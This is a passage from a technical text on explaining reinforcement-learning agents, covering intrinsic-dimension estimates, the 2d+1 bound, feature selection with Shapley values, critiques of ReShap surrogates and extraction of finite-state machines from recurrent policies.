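Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, avoid this by looking only at each point's two nearest neighbours, since a curve looks almost straight over a short enough distance. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points have an even density nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$th power of its radius, so the probability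 that $r_1$ is less than half of $r_2$ is $(1/2)^d$. This is 50% on a line, 25% on a surface and about 0.1% in ten dimensions. In general, for the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$,

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

The density of the points has cancelled out, so it can differ from one region to another as long as it is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios no larger than $\mu$, taking logarithms gives

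$$-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \log \mu$$

which is a straight line with slope $d$. The estimate takes five steps:

1. For each recorded state, find $r_1$ and $r_2$.
2. Calculate $\mu = r_2 / r_1$.
3. Sort the $N$ ratios from smallest to largest and set $F = i/N$ for the $i$th.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
5. Plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

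A shorter calculation, which Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, use as a starting point, skips the fitted line:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

For five ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5, the logarithms add up to 2.0, so the estimate is 5/2.0 = 2.5. Five points are far too few. If the ratios are independent, the standard error is about $\hat d/\sqrt N$, or 1.1 here. With 2,500 points, it falls to 2% of the estimate.

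Facco and colleagues tested the fitted-line version on artificial datasets of 2,500 points. For a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, it gave an estimate of 2.01 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, it gave 14.09 with all the ratios and 13.91 without the largest 10%. Removing the largest 10% made a much bigger difference for a 20-dimensional dataset with many outlying points, raising the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

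If the agent moves steadily and the recording keeps every step, a state's nearest neighbours are often the states just before and after it, at almost equal distances. The ratio is then close to 1 and the estimate becomes enormous, even though the states lie along a curve. Drawing states at random from many episodes mostly avoids this. The method also needs continuous features. The cart has only eight possible states, so in a long recording every state has exact copies at distance zero and the ratio is undefined.

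### Noise and the choice of scale

The estimate also depends on how closely spaced the points are. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. In samples of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise to be negligible, and the estimate was 2, the true dimension of the plane. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so the noise accounted for more of the distance between them and the estimate rose above 2.

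Their remedy is to repeat the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. They tried this on 598 pictures of a face in varying light and poses, each with 4,096 pixels. The estimate levelled off at 3.5 for samples of more than about 400 pictures, close to the accepted value of 3.

Sometimes there is no such range. Di Noia and colleagues placed 20,000 unevenly spaced points on a twisted two-dimensional strip and added noise in 20 dimensions. As they widened the neighbourhood around each point, the estimate kept falling without settling at 2. Their method enlarges each point's neighbourhood separately until the density of points changes noticeably. It then re-estimates the dimension, adjusts the neighbourhoods and repeats. For the strip, it estimated 2.35 dimensions. For 70,000 images of handwritten digits, it lowered the two-neighbour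 estimate from 15.19 to 13.47, and for a smaller collection of digits from 10.43 to 8.05. These differences show how much the choice of scale matters, but the true dimension of the digits is unknown, so it isn't clear which estimates are more accurate.

A recording of an agent has the same problem if it includes sensor noise or the random actions that many algorithms add for exploration. A reported estimate should therefore include the number of states, how the features were scaled and the range of sample sizes over which the estimate stayed stable.

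### A bound from the number of controls

These methods need a recording. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, derive a limit from the number of action dimensions, $d$. They consider the states that an agent attains within a short time of leaving a given state, at a given point in its training. Their theorem is that these states concentrate near a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent) of dimension at most

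$$2d + 1$$

The limit doesn't depend on the number of state features. A robot with six torques has a limit of $2 \times 6 + 1 = 13$, whether its state has 17 numbers or 1,000. The humanoid has 17 torques, so its limit is 35, about a tenth of its 348 state features. Most of that reduction comes from redundant readings, since positions and velocities take up only 45 of the 348. With one control and two state features, the limit is 3, which exceeds the number of features and so gives no information. The theorem requires continuous actions, so it doesn't cover the cart or the Atari agents.

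The proof assumes that the controls enter the equation of motion linearly:

$$\dot s = g(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j(s)\, a_j$$

Here $\dot s$ is the rate of change of the state, $g(s)$ is how the state would drift with no action, and $h_j(s)$ is the direction in which control $j$ pushes it. The proof expands the movement over a short time $t$ into a part proportional to $t$, a part proportional to $t^2$, and a remainder of order $t^3$ that it sets aside. It then counts directions:

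- Each control pushes the state along its own $h_j$, which gives $d$ directions.
- As the state moves, the directions of the pushes change. This second-order effect lies close to one further vector for each control, which gives another $d$.
- The drift carries the state along a curve, which adds one more dimension.

The second of these counts depends on the policy being a very wide neural network. The effect involves products of pairs of actions, which could in general spread the states over up to $d^2$ directions. In the wide limit, these products stay close to their averages over the network's random initial weights, so only one direction per control remains. The probability of finding a state off the manifold falls exponentially with its distance from the manifold.

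The paper does not fully settle the count. The proof outline gives $2d+2$ when the elapsed time varies, and an informal extension to the whole of training gives $2d+3$. For six torques ($d=6$), these are 14 and 15, a small difference for a first estimate.

The assumptions are more restrictive. The environment must be deterministic and its dynamics smooth, but a robot's velocity changes abruptly when its foot strikes the ground. The policy is a two-layer network whose width grows without limit and whose learning rate shrinks to zero. The proof replaces this network with an approximation that is linear in the weights, though not in the state. It also assumes that training uses exact gradients of the action values, which real agents must estimate.

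Tiwari and colleagues checked the linear approximation by training agents to make a simulated cheetah run. The approximate and ordinary networks achieved matching returns once they had more than about 32,000 hidden units, but the networks used in the tests of dimension had 400.

The theorem also fixes the starting state, which limits its use for explaining a finished agent. From a given state, a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment follows a single curve, so the spread the theorem describes comes from differences between policies trained from different random initial weights. A single agent's visited states spread out mainly because its episodes start in different places, and the theorem does not bound that spread.

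### Tests of the bound

Tiwari and colleagues used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, to train agents on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They collected states from the evaluation runs of several agents, drew ten equal-sized random samples for each task, and applied the estimator of Facco and colleagues. In all four tasks, the estimate was below $2d+1$ and far below the number of state features.

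This result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the theorem because the upper limit is generous and the states came from whole episodes, not from short movements away from one state. It does give direct evidence that trained agents on such tasks visit states of low local dimension, whatever the reason.

The other test used a linear system with a single control. Each state variable sets the rate of change of the one before it, and the control drives the last. Control theory shows that a control signal that varies freely over time can steer this system from any state to any other. Tiwari and colleagues instead controlled it with 1,000 random policies from their family of linearised networks, each with 1,024 hidden units, and recorded 500,000 states. They varied the number of state dimensions from 3 to 10. The estimated dimension never exceeded the limit of $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$.

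The test was almost certain to succeed in three dimensions, but the larger cases show that restricting the policies can keep the states in a small part of the space, even though all of it is reachable in principle. However, the policies were random rather than trained.

*On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023) had earlier given a smaller limit of $d+1$, or 7 for a robot with six torques. Its theorem covers all the states that an agent can reach from its starting state under any smooth policy, and it doesn't involve neural networks or training. It assumes that transitions are deterministic and smooth, that changes in the action and in its duration move the state in independent directions, and that the agent cannot return to the same state within a very short time.

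In the proof, the agent holds one action for some length of time. Specifying the action takes $d$ numbers and the duration takes one more, giving $d+1$. But a policy can change its action along the way, which can add many dimensions. In the linear system, a single varying control can reach states throughout a ten-dimensional space. The 2025 theorem allows the action to change with the state, but covers only short times and a narrower family of policies. The $d+1$ figure is therefore not a refinement of $2d+1$, which seems safer to use.

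The 2023 measurements fit this reading. For the cheetah, which has six torques, the estimated dimension was between 7 and 8, slightly above the earlier limit and well below 13.

### Limits of these estimates

None of these methods uses the agent's actions, so they can rank features in the wrong order for an explanation, as happens with the cart. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The cart's three features are independent, so its principal components are the features themselves. The table compares each feature's variance with the highest action agreement a surrogate can reach using that feature alone.

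| Feature | Variance | Share of variance | Best agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fast | 0.2500 | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Obstacle near | 0.0900 | 23.8% | 91.4% |
| Battery low | 0.0384 | 10.1% | 95.0% |

Ranking the features by variance gives the reverse of ranking them by usefulness. Speed has two thirds of the variance, but a surrogate that uses only speed does no better than always driving. The battery has the least variance and is the most useful single feature. An 85% cut-off would keep speed and the obstacle, which together explain 89.9% of the variance, and produce the surrogate that never charges. A 90% cut-off would happen to keep all three features. Rescaling them to equal variance would not help, because PCA could then no longer rank them.

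One can detect this kind of loss by rebuilding each state from the kept components, giving the rebuilt state to the policy and checking whether the action changes. If the action often changes, the cut-off is too low, however much variance the kept components explain.

A single figure can also hide differences between parts of the behaviour. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in states that vary in two dimensions, and 10% recovering from stumbles in states that vary in ten. The average of $\log\mu$ is $1/d$ in each part, so the shorter formula gives

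$$\hat d = \frac{1}{0.9/2 + 0.1/10} \approx 2.2$$

The stumbles hardly affect the estimate, although someone looking for failures most needs to understand them. Separate estimates for normal running and for the states before failures would show the difference.

Describing an agent's behaviour as a whole may take more numbers than the local dimension, even when that dimension is the same everywhere. For example, walking and crawling may each follow a simple cycle. One number then gives the agent's position within a cycle, but a reader also has to know which cycle the agent is in. *Lizard Brain* is about datasets like this, which are simple in each neighbourhood but complicated as a whole.

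Curvature has a similar effect on compression. A regular gait is a closed loop with a local dimension of 1, but rebuilding it from linear components takes at least two, and more if some joints move at several times the frequency of others. In 2023, Tiwari and colleagues forced policy networks to pass the state through a layer of only $d+1$ numbers, while training that layer to preserve distances along the manifold. The narrow networks matched or outperformed ordinary ones on three of four tasks. They failed on Reacher, in which an arm with two torques moves towards a target. There $d+1$ is 3, but the layer needed a width of 7 to match the ordinary network. They suggest that the manifold probably cannot be flattened into three dimensions without distorting its distances, just as a circle cannot be flattened onto a line.

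Both the PCA count and the nearest-neighbour estimate are therefore worth reporting. If PCA needs 20 components to explain 95% of the variance and the nearest-neighbour estimate is 6, the states probably lie on a curved surface, and a linear summary will need more dimensions than a nonlinear one. How large an explanation should be depends on the error at each size, a trade-off studied in rate–distortion theory.

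A low dimension doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. The nearest-neighbour method and the $2d+1$ bound give a number of dimensions but don't identify the coordinates. PCA does identify them, but its mixtures can be as hard to name as the 16 features in the Atari surrogates. Rotating the chosen components within the space they span can concentrate each one on fewer features without losing any more variance. Someone still has to look at the weights and decide whether the result has a sensible name.

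## Keeping a few state features and dropping the rest

Keeping some of the original state features and discarding the others avoids the problem of naming them. The difficulty is choosing which ones to keep, since variance is a poor guide. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and set some episodes aside for testing.
2. Score each feature by how much it matters to the agent's choices.
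3. Rank the features and keep the top $k$.
4. Refit the surrogate using only those $k$ features.
5. Measure its fidelity again on the episodes set aside, next to the majority-action baseline.

Refitting a surrogate after dropping features can give a lower error than deleting those features from an existing surrogate. Suppose a surrogate for the hopping robot sets a torque to half the left knee angle plus half the right, with both angles measured from their averages. Each angle has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Deleting the right knee angle gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A refitted surrogate uses 0.9 times the left knee angle, because the left angle partly predicts the right, and its error is 0.09.

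### Good features and good sets of features

The cart example shows how much the choice of readings depends on the score. The table lists the highest action agreement any surrogate can reach with each set of readings.

| Readings kept | Best agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 91.2% |
| Speed | 91.2% |
| Obstacle | 91.4% |
| Battery | 95.0% |
| Speed and battery | 95.0% |
| Obstacle and battery | 95.0% |
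| Obstacle and speed | 96.2% |
| All three | 100% |

Ranking the readings by the agreement each reaches alone puts the battery first and the obstacle second. Keeping these two gives 95.0% agreement, no better than the battery alone. The obstacle reading helps little without the speed, because a cart near an obstacle is moving fast only half the time.

Forward selection is meant to avoid this by adding one feature at a time and rescoring the rest after each addition. It adds the battery first, and then neither of the other readings improves the result. If selection stops when the gain is zero, the surrogate uses only the battery and never brakes.

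Backward elimination starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers agreement least. Removing the battery lowers agreement by 3.8 points and removing either of the others lowers it by 5.0, so the method removes the battery, which leaves the best pair. But if the explanation can have only one feature, the method ends with the obstacle reading, at 91.4% agreement, because it has already removed the battery, which would have given 95.0%. The best single feature isn't in the best pair, so no ranking of the three features can give the best set at every size.

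Testing every subset solves the problem when there are few features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets: 256 for the simulated spacecraft's eight features, 65,536 for 16 features, and about $6 \times 10^{104}$ for the humanoid's 348. For a task that large, one can at least run both forward selection and backward elimination. If they choose different sets, some features probably matter only in combination.

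A set of readings is sufficient for a decision if the agent takes the same action in every visited state that shares those readings. Two readings are sufficient for each decision the cart makes. For example, when no obstacle is near, the battery reading determines whether the cart charges or drives.

### Shapley values

Shapley values score a feature by what it adds to every possible set of the others. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(C)$ be the payoff when only the features in the set $C$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

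$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding feature $i$ to $C$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from revealing feature $i$ when revealing the features in random order.

To explain an agent's choice of action, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the probability of that action as the payoff. Suppose the cart is moving fast near an obstacle and brakes. The battery reading makes no difference here, so only the order of the other two matters:

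- With no readings, the probability of braking is 5%.
- With only the obstacle reading it is 50%, and with only the speed it is 10%.
- With both it is 100%.

Revealing the obstacle adds 45 points if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 67.5 points. Revealing the speed adds 5 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 27.5. The two values add up to the full rise of 95 points.

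Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give four conditions for a fair division of credit and show that only Shapley values meet them:

- The credits add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.
- A feature that never changes the payoff gets no credit.
- Two features that always add the same amount get equal credit.
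- If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another policy the rest, each feature's credit is the corresponding weighted average.

These conditions are sensible for sharing out credit, but none of them concerns how well a surrogate will do without the low-scoring features. The next table compares four ways of scoring the cart's readings. The third score is a Shapley value with the best possible agreement as the payoff. The fourth averages, over visited states, the absolute Shapley values for the probability of the cart's chosen action. This is a common way to rank features.

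| Reading | Agreement alone | Loss if removed from the full set | Shapley value for agreement | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 95.0% | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Obstacle | 91.4% | 5.0 points | 2.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Speed | 91.2% | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |

Both Shapley scores rank speed last, so keeping the top two features means keeping the battery and the obstacle, which reaches 95.0% instead of 96.2%. The mean absolute score also ranks the wrong reading first. Much of the obstacle's credit comes from cases where the speed is known too, and that credit still counts in the ranking after speed is dropped. Shapley values are useful for finding candidates, but the candidates have to be compared by refitting the surrogate.

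### Filling in the missing features

A policy network needs all its inputs, so calculating $v(C)$ requires an assumption about the missing ones. The marginal method keeps the known values and fills in the others from randomly chosen visited states. The conditional method averages the policy's output over only those visited states that match the known values:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s_C, S_{\bar C})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

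Here $S$ is a random visited state, $s_C$ holds the known values, and $\bar C$ is the set of missing features. If the features are independent, as they are for the cart, the two methods give the same result.

For the humanoid, they can differ greatly because the marginal method can create impossible states, such as one that combines a standing body's joint angles with a crouching body's inertia readings. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had implicitly used the marginal method by applying SHAP to agents. SHAP is a popular software package for Shapley values, and its approximations treat features as independent.

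In 2025, Beechey and colleagues proved that, of all policies that use only the features in $C$, the conditional method's average has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. Refitting a surrogate to those features therefore cannot do better on that measure.

The disadvantage of the conditional method is that it can give credit to a feature the agent ignores. Their example is a vehicle that passes two road signs. The first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so the conditional method credits each with 0.25 of the 0.5 rise in the probability of the correct turn. The marginal method gives the arrow the full 0.5 and the distance nothing, but this requires evaluating what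 the vehicle would do at a sign that points right and gives 2 miles, which doesn't exist.

The conditional method is better for deciding which features a reader needs to predict the agent. It can mislead in an audit of which inputs the agent uses, and the marginal method suits that purpose better even though it produces impossible states. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method in general. They argue that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a score of exactly zero for unused features has little practical value.

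### Correlated features

Redundant features also distort rankings. Suppose the cart has two battery sensors that always give the same reading. The cart behaves as before, but the two sensors now split the battery's Shapley value for agreement, which falls from 3.8 points to 1.9 for each. The obstacle and speed readings stay near 2.5, so the battery drops from first place to last. The top two readings now happen to be the best pair, but keeping only the top one, the obstacle, gives 91.4% agreement, while keeping only the battery would give 95.0%.

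Scoring each feature by the loss from removing it is worse. Removing either battery sensor causes no loss because the other remains, so both score zero. Dropping every feature that scores zero would then remove all information about the battery. If redundant features have high scores, they can fill the top of the list. A list of ten humanoid features, for example, could include several inertia readings that contain the same information.

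One remedy is to group correlated features and score each group as a single player. Beechey and colleagues suggested this in 2023 for tasks with thousands of features, where it would also reduce computation. The explanation can then use whichever feature in the group is easiest to understand. Rescoring after each removal also helps, because the second battery sensor becomes valuable once the first is removed.

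### Scoring for behaviour or for return

A feature can determine an agent's actions without affecting its return. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle at a junction where both routes are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign's Shapley value is large if the payoff is the probability of turning left, but zero if the payoff is the return. An explanation meant to predict which way the vehicle turns must therefore keep the sign, but a surrogate meant to drive the vehicle can drop it.

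To score features by return, their method replaces the policy with the conditional average, either in one state or in all of them, and measures the return of the altered policy. These scores can differ from the scores for behaviour, even in a tiny grid. In one square, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to the return because knowing only the horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely.

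A feature's score for return can be negative. In a simulated taxi task, the agent has to collect a passenger before driving to the destination. Before the pick-up, the destination feature had a negative score because an agent given the destination but not the passenger's location tends to set off too early. The feature doesn't harm the real agent, which has both. Dropping it because of this score would be a mistake, since it becomes important once the passenger is on board.

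Some studies instead apply Shapley values to the agent's prediction of its return. Beechey and colleagues show why this is unsuitable for choosing features, using an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always the same and all nine squares score zero, including the two from which the agent can tell that it must block a winning line.

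*BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return with any measure of behaviour, such as the number of collisions. This would suit a reader who wants one particular habit explained, and the resulting ranking could be quite different from one for the whole policy.

### Estimating Shapley values for many features

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a payoff for each of the $2^n$ subsets of features, and each payoff is an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. The first learns the conditional averages by predicting the policy's action probabilities from visited states, with random features replaced by a value that never normally occurs. Many states look alike once some features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of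 their action probabilities.

The second network predicts the Shapley values $\hat\phi_i$ for a state directly. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i\Big)^2\right]$$

over visited states and random subsets, with the subsets weighted to match the Shapley formula. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the credits add up to the correct total. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the method gives exact values in visited states if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

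Real networks will fall short of that, and *BXRL* notes the resulting approximation error. The Shapley values for agreement of the cart's obstacle and speed readings differ by only 0.1 points, so a small error could swap their order. It would be sensible to repeat the estimate with different random seeds and treat features that change places as tied.

### ReShap and its 16 learned features

The surrogates that Qian and colleagues fitted to game-playing agents have come up several times already. Their method, ReShap, combines Shapley values with surrogates. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded its states and actions, and calculated Shapley values for each state. They then fitted three types of surrogate:

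- a decision tree;
- a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest;
- a linear regression, which computes one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number.

They tested these in *Ms. Pac-Man*, *RoadRunner* and LunarLander, the spacecraft task, with agents trained with the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's. It omits the single-action A2C agents in the two Atari games because every surrogate matches them trivially.

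| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| *RoadRunner*, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| *RoadRunner*, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

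Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. In LunarLander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine and 2 fires the main engine. A surrogate that averages doing nothing and firing the main engine will therefore fire the left engine. *RoadRunner* has 18 actions, so it allows even more of these errors. The same mistake can affect the Shapley values. Beechey and colleagues warned in 2023 that discrete actions cannot be meaningfully averaged, yet ReShap's formula for deterministic policies averages them. Using the probability of each action avoids the problem.

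For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree matched the agent's action in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%. The tree therefore described the agent better by this measure, but it earned less than half the agent's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice as much.

Qian and colleagues use ReShap's Shapley values to describe what influences the agent, not to drop features, and they fit each surrogate to all the features available. In LunarLander, vertical speed scored highest for all three agents. Altitude came second for PPO and DQN, and horizontal position came second for A2C. Refitting the surrogates on the two or three highest-scoring features would have been an easy test, and with eight features, trying every subset would also have been practical.

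They didn't test the choice of 16 features for the Atari games either. They set the image-processing network to output 16 numbers and report no results for other sizes. That network appears to be part of the agent. If so, the agent learned to play using only those 16 numbers, and the results cannot show that 16 would be enough to explain an agent trained without that restriction.

The size of the trees is another problem. Qian and colleagues print the trees cut to three levels to make them readable, but they measured agreement and return on the full trees. The results therefore don't show how well the readable trees describe the agents.

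### The human study

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to use the tree for the PPO agent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Each participant answered four questions, which gave the values of some features and asked which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, and participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers present the results as charts without stating the average accuracy, time or rating, and conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

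This is weak evidence for 16 features, or for any other number, because the study didn't compare the tree with one that used more or fewer features. The questions also supplied the feature values, so participants only had to compare numbers with thresholds. Someone watching the game couldn't do this. Because the features are opaque, following the tree doesn't reveal which ghosts or pellets the agent responds to.

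The questions don't seem to match the tree either. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the path that the paper traces through its tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds no higher than about 20. A tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, from 2025, tests features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. The participants probably saw that tree, and if so, the study's results don't apply to the surrogates in the table above.

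### The earlier version of ReShap

The 2025 paper is apparently an earlier version of the same work, since it shares two authors, the 16-feature network, both Atari games and much of its text with the later one. It extends SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao for tasks with two actions and a few named features. SILVER compares Shapley values to find states on the boundary between the two actions, then fits a linear formula to those states.

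The 2025 version extends this to more actions in four steps:

1. List the Shapley values of each recorded state and sort these lists into as many clusters as there are actions.
2. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose list is closest to being equally far from both centres.
3. Ask the agent which action it takes in that state.
4. Fit the surrogate to these boundary states alone.

Nine actions form 36 pairs and 18 actions form 153, so each surrogate learned from only 36 or 153 states from 1,000 episodes. These states were also unusual by design. ReShap instead fits its surrogates to every recorded state.

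The 2025 and 2026 results differ accordingly. For the DQN agent in *Ms. Pac-Man*, logistic regression did better than the tree in 2025 and worse in 2026. For the DQN agent in *RoadRunner*, the 2025 tree earned a higher return than the agent although it matched only 54.7% of its actions, while the 2026 tree earned 98.9% of the agent's return. By contrast, the 2025 logistic regression for the PPO agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* matched 82.9% of actions but performed poorly. The human study had 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning.

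It is hard to say how much of this comes from the larger training set. The agents probably differed too, since the A2C agents used several actions in 2025 and only one in 2026.

In a small comparison in the later paper, Qian and colleagues applied SILVER and ReShap to agents that balance a pole on a moving base, a task with four named features. The resulting linear formulas earned similar returns. For the PPO agent, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weight, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight. If both formulas describe the same agent, at least one is wrong about how the agent weighs these features, and we can't tell which from the returns.

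### Distilling a policy into a linear one

A surrogate with few features or a simple form cannot match the agent everywhere, so it matters where its errors fall. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train a linear surrogate to concentrate on the decisions that affect the return. Their surrogate is a logistic regression with a weighted sum for each action. In outline, training maximises

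$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \big(\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^2\right]$$

over states that the agent visits. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the value error with its sign reversed, so the first term penalises costly mistakes. The second penalises any difference from the agent's probabilities, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

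The linear method needs only a fixed recording of the agent and its estimated action values, while DAgger and VIPER have to query the agent again in the states that the surrogate reaches. The linear method is therefore easier to apply to old data, but it cannot correct errors in states the agent never visited.

Dispoto and colleagues first tested it on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, designed so that many actions applied the same force. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes and six random seeds, including the advantage gave a higher average return and less variation than imitation alone. This is expected because imitation penalises a surrogate for choosing a different action number even when the force is identical. In a task with 50 actions, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, imitation alone was enough.

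Their third test used an agent that trades a financial asset. The agent reads the time, prices and volumes from an order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell. At each step it can buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing, and its reward depends on the next price change. The original policy consists of large collections of decision trees. The standard importance scores for these trees were high for most of the features.

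The linear surrogate had large weights on just two features, the volumes at the best buying and selling prices. These weights were similar in size and opposite in sign. Dispoto and colleagues summarise the policy as buying if the buying volume is larger and selling short if the selling volume is larger. This makes sense, since many waiting buyers tend to push the price up.

The two-feature rule still needs the last two steps of the procedure, which are to measure its profit and its agreement with the agent. Dispoto and colleagues obtained the rule by inspecting the linear policy's weights. They plot profit for the linear policy, which uses all the features, and describe it as satisfactory compared with the original agent's. The simulation also had no transaction costs, and a rule that trades this often could lose money if it had to pay them.

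The agent may use the other features even though their weights are small. Decision trees can use a feature in ways that no weighted sum can express, such as responding to a price only at certain times of day. This may be why the trees' importance scores and the linear weights disagree. Checking how often the linear policy and the agent choose different trades, and whether those cases have anything in common, would show whether the two volumes are enough.

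## Replacing states with discrete codes or clusters

One way to simplify a policy is to sort the agent's states into a small number of groups and draw a diagram with an action for each group and arrows to the groups that follow. The number of groups sets the level of compression. A surrogate, even one with only a few features, instead gives the reader a tree or formula to apply to every new state.

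The number of groups can be very small. The cart takes only three actions, so three groups, one per action, reproduce its policy with 100% agreement. But a reader still needs all three sensor readings to tell which group the cart is in, and the number of groups doesn't reflect that.

Researchers have formed the groups either by converting a network's internal numbers into discrete codes or by clustering the states in a recording.

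### Reading a finite-state machine from a recurrent policy

Some agents need a memory because the present observation doesn't tell them enough. A recurrent policy stores its memory as a list of numbers, $h_t$. At each step, the network extracts features $f_t$ from the observation, chooses an action from the memory, and updates the memory:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$$

The numbers in $h_t$ are continuous and unlabeled, so it is hard to tell what the agent remembers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, replaced them with discrete codes. Their quantized bottleneck network is an autoencoder whose middle layer rounds each unit's value to −1, 0 or +1. A layer of $B$ units can produce up to $3^B$ codes. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would normally stop the network from learning,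 so they ignored the rounding when calculating gradients.

The method has six steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its features and memories.
2. Train one bottleneck network to rebuild the features and another to rebuild the memories.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that all its information passes through the codes.
4. If the policy now performs worse, fine-tune it to match the original action probabilities.
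5. Run it again and list every memory code, every observation code and every transition between memory codes.
6. Merge the codes that behave identically.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action, and the current state and observation symbol determine the next state. It comes from the agent's own network with two layers added, unlike a decision tree fitted from outside the network. Fine-tuning weakens this advantage because it changes the network that the machine describes.

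### How an error in the codes enlarges the machine

The merging in the last step is called minimisation. Two states can merge if they have the same action and each observation leads them to states that can also merge. The next table shows a small machine that accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an even number of 1s. A 0 leaves the state unchanged.

| State | Action | Next state after a 1 |
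|---|---|---|
| A1 | Accept | B1 |
| B1 | Reject | A2 |
| A2 | Accept | B2 |
| B2 | Reject | A1 |

A1 and A2 are both accepting states, and reading a 1 in either leads to a rejecting state. B1 and B2 are both rejecting states, and reading a 1 in either leads to an accepting state. No input string distinguishes A1 from A2 or B1 from B2, so minimisation merges each pair and leaves two states.

Suppose a coding error sends B2 to B1 after a 1, instead of to A1. B1 and B2 then behave differently and cannot merge. A1 and A2 cannot merge either, because they lead to B1 and B2. This one wrong transition doubles the minimal machine from two states to four and makes the explanation less accurate.

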